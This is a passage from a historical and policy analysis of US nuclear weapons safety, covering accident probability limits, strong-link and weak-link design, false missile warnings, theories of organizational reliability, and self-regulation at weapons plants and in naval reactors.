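One-point safety would not have helped if Goldsboro's last switch had failed. Walske had set separate limits for that kind of danger a month earlier. The chance of an accidental nuclear detonation had to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and operation, before it received its arming signal. In an accident or another abnormal condition, the limit was one in a million on each occasion.

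Stevens explains how officials arrived at these figures. An earlier requirement allowed a chance of one in a million, without making it clear whether this applied to each year, each weapon or the whole stockpile. Walske worried about the political effect if people took it to mean each weapon. With about 10,000 weapons, the national risk would then be

10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ = 10⁻²,

or one in 100, which no official could defend. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million for each weapon in an accident, so Walske kept that figure for accidents. He chose one in a billion for ordinary conditions, which brought the national risk down to one in 100,000. The limits were therefore judgments about what risk the government could defend, made before anyone had shown that the weapons met them. Walske's letter assumed that they would add nothing to the cost or development time of new weapons.

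### Strong links, weak links and exclusion regions

Sandia's safety engineers did not trust calculations of very small accident probabilities. Military contractors would estimate the chance of each possible cause of an accident and multiply the results, sometimes reaching figures far below one in a billion. No accident data could support numbers that small. To see how hard the problem was, Stevens's department analyzed a simplified circuit that it described, for secrecy, as the wiring of an electric stove. The computer analysis suggested far more possible paths to failure than anyone could check.

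The engineers therefore stopped trying to predict everything a damaged circuit might do and looked for a design in which a few parts would behave predictably in an accident, whatever the rest of the weapon did. By mid-1969 they had an approach that used three kinds of protection.

An exclusion region is a part of the weapon enclosed by barriers that keep electricity away from the components needed to fire the detonators. Electricity can enter only through strong links, which are switches built to stay open in a crash or fire, and a modern weapon has two of them. One closes only when it receives a specific coded signal from the operator, and the other only when it detects the right kind of motion, such as the spin or path of a weapon in flight. A weak link is a part that the weapon cannot fire without and that fails early in an accident, for example when it gets too hot. It is inside the same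 region as the strong links, so a fire heats them together and disables the weak link before the strong links can fail.

The coded signal addresses the main weakness at Goldsboro. A stray 28 volts could close the old ready-safe switch, but a damaged wire is very unlikely to produce a particular pattern of pulses by chance. The motion sensor might have helped less, because the bomb fell much as it would have in an attack. This is why the design relies on more than one strong link.

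Insensitive high explosives are much less likely than conventional ones to detonate in a fire or crash, so they make accidents that spread plutonium, like the one at Palomares, less likely. They also contain only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). A weapon therefore needs a greater weight and volume of them, which reduces the range or payload of the missile or aircraft carrying it. Between 1968 and 1970, Sandia and Los Alamos studied a bomb with a hard case that would protect it even in a plane crash, but the case also made the bomb heavier and several inches wider. Stevens thought the Air Force would probably not want it.

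### From warning to repair

The new electrical system did not reach the stockpile until 1977, in one model of the B61 bomb. But the aging F-4 fighters that carried the bomb in Europe could not send the coded signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it on the ground, as late as possible. The Air Force instead bypassed the strong link when loading the bombs, so they stood on peacetime alert without one of their two main safeguards against accidental detonation.

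Older bombs took longer to get the new safety system. Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973, and by the end of the year he had concluded that the bombs carried by aircraft were a serious risk. He proposed retrofitting them with the system. His staff put the idea to Sandia's senior managers in February 1974. Some were indifferent and others opposed it. Two vice presidents argued that retrofitting would suggest Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, and that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones. Sandia's managers had their reputation to protect, and they preferred to develop new weapons. The prospect of lost profits doesn't explain their resistance, because AT&T ran Sandia without profit.

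Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took the matter to the government. On November 15, 1974, Fowler wrote to Ernest Graves, the general in charge of the government's nuclear weapons work, proposing a ten-year program to retire or modify seven types of weapon and replace four others. In the meantime, Fowler wanted officials to tell the defense secretary about the risk and to keep the older bombs off alert aircraft unless they were absolutely required for national security.

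According to Stevens, officials mostly responded by delaying, asking for detailed studies of each weapon system. Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's senior nuclear weapons official and a former Sandia manager, visited the laboratory with Graves. Engineers showed them burned and crushed weapon parts, including a charred circuit board, to demonstrate that damaged circuits could behave unpredictably. Both men reacted angrily. The engineers kept giving the briefing, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had heard it.

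Stevens was a participant and had strong reason to side with the engineers, but later reviews support his account of the delay. In 1985, a presidential task group called it "distressing" that the government had identified technical ways to improve safety in 1973 but had begun modifying weapons only in 1984. A 1988 review for the Energy Department found that attention to safety had waned and that the potential for an accident was still unacceptable.

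In 1990 Congress asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to look at the problem. Their report to the House committee found that many older weapons still did not meet modern safety criteria. The stockpile improvement program had given priority to producing new weapons, and the military had favored yield and missile range over safety. Pentagon policy called for the greatest safety "consistent with operational requirements," which allowed safety to come second. For more than three years the Energy Department's top weapons post had been vacant or filled only temporarily.

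New weapons could have the same problem. In 1983, designers chose conventional high explosives for the Trident II submarine missile's warheads, which sat close to a rocket motor whose propellant could also detonate. The panel asked whether the country should redesign the missile. It also recommended modern electrical safety systems for every weapon, and insensitive explosives and fire-resistant cores for those carried by aircraft. It saw no technical reason to delay these improvements to existing weapons. In any dispute, the panel wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who believed a weapon was safe.

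By then the government was modifying nuclear artillery shells and had taken one type of short-range missile off its alert bombers after the weapons laboratories' concerns became public. Publicity may have helped, but the Cold War was also ending, which made these weapons easier to give up. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the government had dealt with most of the panel's concerns by 1995, largely by retiring weapons.

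The Air Force ended airborne alert much faster. It stopped the flights in 1968, the year of the Thule crash, but that was two years after Palomares and, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) points out, seven years after Goldsboro. Besides the accidents, the Defense Department cited the rising cost of the flights and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. The Air Force could stop the flights with an order, and by then it needed them less. Modifying thousands of bombs would take years and compete with new bombs for money, and the accident it was meant to prevent had not happened.

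Only one of the 32 listed accidents happened after 1968. Ending the airborne alert flights must have helped, although some of the earlier accidents happened on transport flights or on the ground.

### What a record without nuclear explosions can prove

Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, prepared for Congress in 1990, called the nuclear safety record of American weapons perfect. It was, in the sense that none had exploded by accident. But 32 accidents are too few to establish that the risk was very low. If each has the same probability *p* of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of seeing none in *n* accidents is

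(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The largest value of *p* that is reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. Solving for it gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear detonation, but that record alone cannot rule out a risk of about 9 percent, or one in eleven, for each accident, though the true risk may have been far lower.

Even that figure is too favorable, because 16 of the accidents involved no complete weapon. Counting only the 15 that did raises the upper bound to about 18 percent. Those 15 accidents involved at least 29 weapons, and counting each weapon separately would bring the bound back to about 10 percent, but bombs on the same aircraft go through the same crash and so are not independent tests.

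Confirming Walske's limit of one in a million from the record alone would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion, or three million years at the historical rate of about one accident a year. If all 29 weapons had met the limit, the chance of any of them exploding would have been about 3 in 100,000. But most of these accidents happened before the limit existed, and what happened to the switches at Goldsboro and in 1962 suggests that some weapons of the time were far from meeting it. These near misses are better evidence of the risk than the fact that none of the accidents ended in a nuclear explosion.

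Engineering evidence can support stronger safety claims because engineers can test a weapon's parts separately, whereas they could never put whole weapons through millions of crashes. Suppose an explosion requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails in one accident in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both will fail in one accident in a million. About 3,000 successful tests of each safeguard would support its one-in-a-thousand figure at the same level of confidence. There is also a physical explanation for why strong links should hold, which skeptics can test by burning or crushing them.

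The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. One crash may damage both, or a crew may bypass one, as the Air Force did on the F-4s. The Army made a similar mistake in the early 1970s, when it gave Walske a very low calculated risk for its Safeguard antimissile system. Stevens objected that the figure might hold in normal conditions but not in an accident. A follow-up study found that one short circuit from a large generator could burn out a safety switch and trigger the launch circuits of the system's Sprint missile. The Army had to keep each warhead disconnected until just before crews lowered the completed missile into its silo.

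A government-run AGI project also could not prove that its risk was small by pointing to a few years without a catastrophe. It would need some equivalent of strong links, meaning safeguards whose failures researchers could test separately, and a good reason to think that no single cause could defeat them all.

### Weapons accidents in other countries

Much less is known about weapons accidents outside the United States. The Soviet Union had them too, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016), but neither the Soviet Union nor China published anything comparable to the American list. McNamara told colleagues in 1963 that the Soviet Union was probably spending less than the United States on preventing accidental launches, but this was a guess. Without accident counts or an exposure base, nobody can tell whether the American military was safer than others. An accidental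 nuclear explosion would have been hard to hide from foreign instruments, so there has probably never been one in any country, but a burned bomb or a switch found in the wrong position is much easier to keep secret.

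## False warnings of attack and the dispute over organizational learning

A government could also start a nuclear war by mistaking a false warning for a real attack and firing back, even if every weapon worked as designed. The United States had serious false warnings in 1979 and 1980, and the Soviet Union had one in 1983. Scholars disagree about whether the safeguards worked or both countries were lucky.

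### How a false warning arises

In 1980 American satellites could detect the heat of rocket motors, and radars on the ground could track the missiles a few minutes later. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, analyzed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon, a backup command post in Maryland and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The designers used two kinds of sensor because other heat sources detected by satellite were unlikely to show up as missiles on radar.

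Officers had to sort out doubtful signals every day. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) count 3,703 routine conferences between the command posts from January 1979 through June 1980. Another 147 conferences concerned detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms reached the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. None reached the last level, which brings in the president. Officers had little time to assess a signal, because a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine's missile can take less.

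### Test data in November 1979

On November 9, 1979, displays at all four command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack. At least ten fighters took off, bomber crews went to their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post left without him. The alarm ended after the warning center contacted the radar stations, which had detected no attack (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). Some officers had doubted the warning from the beginning because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

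Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation got into the live display in a way that nobody could reproduce. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but could not get the funding.

NORAD's briefers told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. A later National Security Archive posting makes this harder to believe, because it reports that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

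### A faulty chip in June 1980

The next serious alarm came in the early hours of June 3, 1980. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs it from declassified documents, which disagree on some details:

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
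| 2:28–2:29 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything; the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37–2:39 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles, and its duty officer calls a conference |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
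| 2:54–2:58 | NORAD formally reports no attack, and the conference and SAC's alert end |

NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to 2s, and NORAD's staff had no display of what their own equipment was sending.

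Officers at the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false, according to Hart and Goldwater. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. One display showed that 220 missiles had already landed.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. reporting an attack by 2,200 Soviet missiles. He was about to phone the president when he learned in another call that other warning systems showed no launches. Many accounts date this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on June 3, 1980, which fits the time of the call.

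Three days later NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning recurred. SAC again had its crews start their engines. The conference lasted only about two minutes, but SAC stayed on alert for another 13. Podvig concludes that having a person in the loop guarantees little if that person follows a checklist that assumes an attack may come at any moment. He adds that if an AI system had produced the display, calling NORAD might have settled nothing, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached its answer.

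### Sunlight on clouds in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov had learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and neither radar nor telescopes confirmed the launches. He told his commanders it was a false alarm (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*).

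Sunlight probably caused the false warning. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculate that the satellite, a missile field in Montana and the Sun were in line at that moment. The Soviet designers had chosen a low viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light, but high clouds could have reflected sunlight to the satellite with little air above them to weaken it.

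Petrov made a good decision under pressure, but the story often told, that he prevented a nuclear war, probably exaggerates how much depended on him. Podvig told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything on the basis of that alarm. Petrov was several levels down the chain of command, and Soviet leaders would have fired only after nuclear explosions on their own soil. In the 2000 article, however, Podvig and his coauthors called it unclear who could order a launch at the time.

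### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory in a 1984 book that drew on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow wrote of Three Mile Island, "The system caused the accident, not the operators," in a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019).

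Todd La Porte and other researchers developed high reliability theory by studying organizations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as the crews of American aircraft carriers. They found that leaders in these organizations put safety first, backups covered for failed parts, and people close to a danger had the authority to act on it. The organizations also trained constantly and studied their near misses.

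Serious accidents could be rare under either theory, so a few decades without one can't show which is right. The theories differ more about near misses. High reliability theorists would expect backups to catch failures, and near misses to become less common as the organization learns. Perrow's theory implies that backups will cause new failures, and that blame and competing goals will hinder learning.

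### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan compared these predictions with the history of US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have suited high reliability theory, since the forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid a disaster. His publisher, Princeton University Press, says he used formerly classified archives. The papers he gave to the National Security Archive include NORAD's account of its briefing for Hart, NORAD's chronology of the 1980 alarms and part of a Pacific Command history.

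Sagan found a series of dangerous mistakes during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On October 25 a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. This set off an alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, where faulty signals led pilots to believe that war might have begun. They were heading for takeoff when an official drove onto the runway to stop them. On October 28 a radar crew picked up a satellite near Cuba just as someone was running a test tape of a missile attack, and reported a missile heading for Florida. The crew realized the mistake only when no explosion followed. But SAC's bombers flew some 20 million miles on airborne alert around that time without a reported accident, which high reliability theorists could fairly count in their favor.

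His argument about redundancy, or the use of backups, concerned the warning radar at Thule in Greenland. On November 24, 1961, SAC lost all contact with NORAD and with its three main radar sites. The links were supposed to be independent, so a simultaneous failure looked like an attack, and bomber crews across the United States started their engines. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a B-52 flying near Thule reached the base by radio. A bomber overhead was therefore a useful backup for the telephone lines.

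The aircraft meant to rule out a false warning also created a new risk of one. If the B-52 that crashed near the base in 1968 had caused a nuclear explosion, SAC could have lost contact with its radar at the moment of the blast, which would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists three ways Sagan thought extra safeguards could do harm. One cause can defeat several safeguards, people may leave a check to somebody else, and a feeling of safety may encourage risk-taking. A computer simulation of adding guards to a security system supported two of the three. Sagan gives a real example in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*. In 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana because everyone assumed someone else had checked what they were.

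Sagan also thought that organizations had reasons to misread their near misses. Blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape protected the people who had designed the system, and admitting a deeper fault would have cast doubt on the nuclear deterrent. In November 1979 sources told *The New York Times* that the alarm had not been serious enough for top officials to be notified. The State Department told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Sagan found that there had been no earlier alert. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser there, wrote privately of a "complacency about handling [false alerts] that disturbs me."

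### Replies to Sagan

La Porte and his colleague Gene Rochlin disputed whether Sagan had stated their theory correctly. Other safety researchers reject parts of both theories. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the high reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. But Leveson is more hopeful than Perrow that better engineering and management can make such systems safe.

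The most obvious reply is that no accidental war ever happened. Hart and Goldwater found that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly," because people recognized the computer's error and took no step they couldn't reverse. After engines were started, an attack would still have needed several more decisions by senior leaders. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings* relies on their report to deny that the alarms nearly led to war. In March 1980 one Soviet test missile seemed at first to threaten Alaska, Canada and Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that the resulting conference had ended within five minutes and that White House procedures had "worked well."

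Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testified as head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Sagan replied to the optimists that the same errors could have ended worse in a crisis, or if real Soviet missile tests had coincided with them.

A near miss can support either side, depending on what stopped it. In June 1980 the officers could check NORAD's figures against satellites and radars that the faulty chip couldn't affect, a safeguard that would probably have worked in a crisis too. In 1962 an official happened to reach the runway in time, and nobody should rely on such luck. Sagan's own verdict was mixed. In a passage reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that the military had controlled its weapons "with less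 success than we knew" but with more success than anyone should reasonably have expected.

### What survivors can infer from a clean record

Only people who are still alive can look back and count the near misses, so a record without a catastrophe may make the past look safer than it was. Suppose a country has ten serious false warnings, and the chance that each one leads to nuclear war is either 1 percent or 10 percent. The chance of getting through all ten is

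0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 percent or 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent.

To an observer on another planet, a clean record would favor the lower risk by 90 to 35, or about 2.6 to 1. But if a war would have killed everyone on Earth, then everyone who looks back finds a clean record, whatever the risk was. If *q* is the chance of getting through all ten warnings and *s* is the share of people who would survive a war, the expected share of living people who see a clean record is

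*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*).

| Share of people who survive a war | Living people who see a clean record, 1 percent risk | Living people who see a clean record, 10 percent risk | Support for the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 35% | 2.6 to 1 |
| Half | 95% | 52% | 1.8 to 1 |
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1, or no support |

Some philosophers reject this correction. They argue that people are more likely to be alive if the risk was low, so being alive is evidence of safety, which brings the ratio back to 2.6 to 1.

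The correction matters only when an accident would kill a large share of the people who might have recorded it. A single explosion at Goldsboro would have left plenty of witnesses, so the limits calculated from the 32 weapons accidents don't need it. A nuclear war would probably fall between the table's first and last rows. With the correction, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety and the details of each near miss matter more, but this does not show that the risk was high.

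Poor records can also hide near misses. Before June 1980, NORAD did not count false messages caused by its own equipment, and its spokesmen could only suggest that there were two or three a year.

### What the organizations learned

After the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD finally got separate test computers. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) puts their cost at $16 million. According to Hart and Goldwater, approvals that usually took 12 to 18 months took less than two months, and the new facility began work on September 29, 1980. By then, a faulty chip had caused trouble in another part of the system.

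NORAD missed an early sign of that trouble. On May 28, 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup post in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, though NORAD began a technical investigation. The fault returned six days later.

The June alarms led to quick repairs. By October NORAD had taken the missile counts out of its test messages and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC told its duty officer to check NORAD's figures against the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft. NORAD had started looking for the fault before the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Hart and Goldwater to investigate. This is the kind of learning that high reliability theorists expect. Perrow could reply that the second alarm came from a message designed to make the system more dependable.

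The Soviet Union also apparently made a repair the year after Petrov's alarm, when it began using a backup satellite that viewed the American missile fields from a different angle. According to Forden and colleagues, Petrov believed that investigators had tried to blame him because they didn't want to admit that the equipment had been rushed into service.

Expensive changes took much longer, even with outside pressure. In 1978 GAO recommended replacing NORAD's computers, a standard military type that was inadequate for NORAD's work. According to another GAO report, the Air Force accepted the deficient system anyway in September 1979, two months before the first big alarm. In 1982 the Defense Department promised new computers by 1987, but by 1985 the date had slipped to 1992 at the earliest. Bowsher also told Congress that false reports had not stopped. A House committee had asked for progress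 reports every three months, which the department considered "a little much," and his staff found no sign that it had sent any. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years, no phase of the five modernization programs was in operation.

Outsiders sometimes waited even longer to learn how officials judged a near miss. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983. Its report stayed secret until 2015, when the National Security Archive obtained it after a 12-year fight, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

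## Self-regulation and outside oversight of state programs

For most of the Cold War, nobody outside the American nuclear weapons complex had clear authority to stop unsafe work in it. The federal agency that owned the plants also wrote their safety rules and inspected them, an arrangement called self-regulation. The same agency answered to the president for the number of bombs the plants made. Self-regulation went badly at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, but the Navy's reactor program also largely regulated itself and has never reported a reactor accident.

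### The Atomic Energy Commission as owner and regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both producing weapons and keeping the work safe. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and told the Commission to both promote and license the new industry. Critics thought an agency promoting nuclear power would regulate it too leniently. Congress eventually agreed and split the Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian licensing, while the weapons plants went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

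The split dealt with the conflict of interest only on the civilian side. The Energy Department kept the power to regulate its own reactors (Brumfiel 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*), and most weapons plants never needed an outside license. The 1970 law that created a federal workplace safety inspectorate left nuclear safety at these plants to the Commission. The department also argued that the main hazardous waste law didn't apply to its weapons work. A federal judge rejected that argument in 1984, in a case about the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, which had lost or could not account for about 2 million pounds of mercury.

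Self-regulation had some advantages. The people who knew most about plutonium already worked for the program, and outsiders would have needed security clearances and years of training. The agency that owned a plant could also order repairs without going to court. But the same managers were responsible for both output and safety, and their superiors could notice a missed delivery much more easily than a risk that had not yet caused an accident.

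### Who paid when something went wrong

The contractors that ran the plants took little financial risk. DuPont had agreed to build Hanford for a fee of one dollar, on condition that the government covered its liabilities. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 wrote such protection into law. If a nuclear accident at a government plant harmed the public, the government would pay the damages the contractor owed, up to a legal limit, even if the contractor had been grossly negligent.

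The government probably could not have hired contractors without indemnifying them. No insurer could price a secret process with a small chance of enormous damage, and officials in Washington made many of the decisions that determined the risk. But indemnity removed one of the main reasons a private company has to be careful. In 1988 Congress tried to restore some of that incentive by letting the Department of Energy fine its contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. It exempted several nonprofit operators, however, including the University of California, which ran Los Alamos, and did not narrow the exemption until 2005.

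### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant made plutonium pits about 16 miles northwest of Denver. Dow Chemical ran it for the government from the early 1950s until 1975, when Rockwell International took over. Plutonium scraps can catch fire by themselves in air, so workers handled the metal in gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls.

On September 11, 1957, plutonium ignited in a glovebox whose windows were made of flammable plastic. The fire spread to the filters meant to keep plutonium out of the exhaust air, and some plutonium escaped. Firefighters tried carbon dioxide, which didn't work, and then used water, despite the risk of a nuclear chain reaction. The public heard about the fire but little about the plutonium.

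On May 11, 1969, plutonium ignited in another building and the fire spread along a line of connected gloveboxes. Their plastic windows fed it, as did flammable shielding that managers had installed to protect workers from neutrons. Firefighters again had to use water. It was one of the costliest industrial accidents the country had seen, and the cleanup took about two years. Because the roof held, much less plutonium escaped than in 1957. A Commission official later told Congress that a somewhat larger fire could have contaminated hundreds of square miles.

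The second fire was similar enough to the first to count as a failure to learn. It led to sprinklers and other fire protection, but outsiders discovered the contamination outside the plant. Edward Martell, a chemist at an atmospheric research center in nearby Boulder, and his colleagues tested soil near the plant after the 1969 fire and found plutonium, learning more about the plant's surroundings than the government had told its neighbors in more than a decade. The Commission confirmed the finding, but traced most of the plutonium to drums of contaminated oil that had leaked outdoors for years.

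The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched Rocky Flats on June 6, 1989, after a lengthy investigation into illegal waste handling. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals and concluded that the most dramatic allegation, secret nighttime burning of waste, was unfounded. Members of the grand jury had wanted to indict people at both Rockwell and the Energy Department, and a congressional inquiry criticized the settlement as too lenient. The department had paid Rockwell millions of dollars in performance bonuses during the violations.

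Plutonium work at the plant stopped in late 1989 and never fully resumed. After the Cold War ended, the government closed the plant and finished the cleanup in 2005, at a cost of about $7 billion. Nearby landowners sued Dow and Rockwell in 1990 and settled in 2016 for $375 million, which the government paid because it had indemnified the companies.

### The Safety Board and the proposals for a regulator

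The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 drew attention to Hanford's N Reactor, which, like the Chernobyl reactor, used graphite to slow neutrons. The Department of Energy shut it down in January 1987. In 1988 congressional investigators released a memo in which DuPont had listed 30 serious reactor incidents at Savannah River since 1957, most of them unknown to the public. That year Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which later warned about lapses in criticality safety at Los Alamos.

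The Board has five seats, a technical staff and inspectors based at several sites. It can investigate, hold hearings and send the energy secretary formal recommendations, which it normally makes public. The secretary must respond but may reject them. One recent secretary rejected a recommendation on the safety of the tritium plants at Savannah River. The Board cannot fine anyone or close a plant, and it has no authority over the design of nuclear weapons or over naval reactors.

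| Overseer | Role at weapons plants | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Owns the plants and regulates nuclear safety | Can stop work or fine contractors |
| Safety Board | Reviews nuclear safety from outside | Can issue recommendations, which the secretary may reject |
| States and the Environmental Protection Agency | Regulate hazardous waste and pollution | Can impose fines and refuse or revoke permits |
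| NRC | Has almost no role, apart from a few special cases | Can refuse a license where one is required |

In 1995 an advisory committee appointed by the Department of Energy recommended outside regulation of nearly all the department's nuclear safety. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary accepted the recommendation in 1996 and wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to be the regulator. The two agencies ran trials at three facilities, and the NRC concluded that it could regulate them with few changes and at modest cost. In 1999 a later secretary, Bill Richardson, decided that the benefits did not justify the expense and disruption, and the plan was abandoned. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had also advised Congress against a new regulator for weapons plants.

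Some of the objections to outside regulation were reasonable. Many buildings were too old to meet modern licensing standards, and a regulator used to power reactors would have had to learn about warhead assembly. But the trials had left out the weapons plants, so they did not show whether outside regulation could work where it would be hardest. Congress kept an adviser that could embarrass the department but depended on it for access.

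### Compensation and cleanup

Under self-regulation, the department often helped its contractors fight claims from workers who fell ill. It changed course around 2000, when officials acknowledged that weapons work had made people sick. A 2000 law offers $150,000 and medical care to workers with certain cancers and with lung disease from beryllium, a metal used in weapons. A second part, added in 2004, covers other toxic exposures. The program has paid out more than $20 billion. A separate 1990 law compensates some uranium miners and people downwind of nuclear tests, but it has never covered people downwind of Hanford.

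The department reports a remaining environmental liability of more than $500 billion, most of it for cleaning up after weapons production. For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed cutting the annual cleanup budget from $8.6 billion to $8.2 billion, partly to pay for new weapons work, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*. At that rate, spending $500 billion would take about 60 years. Some of this cost was unavoidable, since any plutonium program leaves waste, but the managers who decided to bury or dump the waste could leave the cleanup costs to later governments.

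### Naval reactors

Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, began the American nuclear submarine program in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. The program was state-run, secret and urgent. Its first submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955, when hardly anyone had built a reactor to produce useful power. The program has accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) and reports no reactor accident.

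Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, which gave him technical authority over reactors from design to disposal, and an admiral who wanted a ship sooner could not overrule him on reactor safety. He preferred cautious designs. When the sodium-cooled reactor on the second submarine, *Seawolf*, had problems, he replaced it with the water-cooled type that *Nautilus* used. He also had new reactor types built and run on land before crews relied on them at sea.

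Rickover believed that nobody is really responsible for a job unless one named person is, and he applied this to himself by going on the first sea trials of nearly every nuclear ship. He personally interviewed officers who wanted to join. Recruits spent about six months in classrooms and another six operating a reactor on land, then had to qualify again on their own ship. Examiners from outside the ship tested the crew regularly. Rickover's representatives at shipyards and contractors reported to him instead of to local managers, and ship captains wrote to him directly about problems.

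When Rickover retired, President Reagan issued an order preserving his office's powers and giving its director an eight-year term, and Congress later put the arrangement into law. Civilian reactor experts reviewed the program's designs and gave some outside advice, but the program regulated itself more fully than the weapons plants did. Its record is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that self-regulation always fails. Rickover separated authority over safety from responsibility for meeting the fleet's schedule, and he kept both inside the state.

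The record needs some qualification. It comes mainly from the program itself, and "no reactor accident" does not mean that nothing went wrong. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy thought the likely cause was a burst seawater pipe, but the reactor had shut down and the crew couldn't restart it quickly enough to drive the boat upward. In 2014 the Navy expelled 34 sailors for cheating on qualification exams at a reactor training site. The numbers have limits too. By the method used above for weapons accidents, zero accidents in 7,000 reactor-years can't rule out a risk of

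1 − 0.05^(1/7000) ≈ 0.00043,

or about one in 2,300 per reactor-year. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that would mean an accident every 23 years or so.

The US Army had a much worse experience with reactors than the Navy, though both belonged to the same government and worked with the same Atomic Energy Commission. In January 1961, a three-man crew was reconnecting the control rods after maintenance at the Army's SL-1 reactor in Idaho. The job required lifting the central rod by hand about four inches. Someone raised it about twenty, and the resulting power surge killed all three. The design allowed a single rod to start a runaway reaction, and the rods had been sticking for months, but the reactor had stayed in use.

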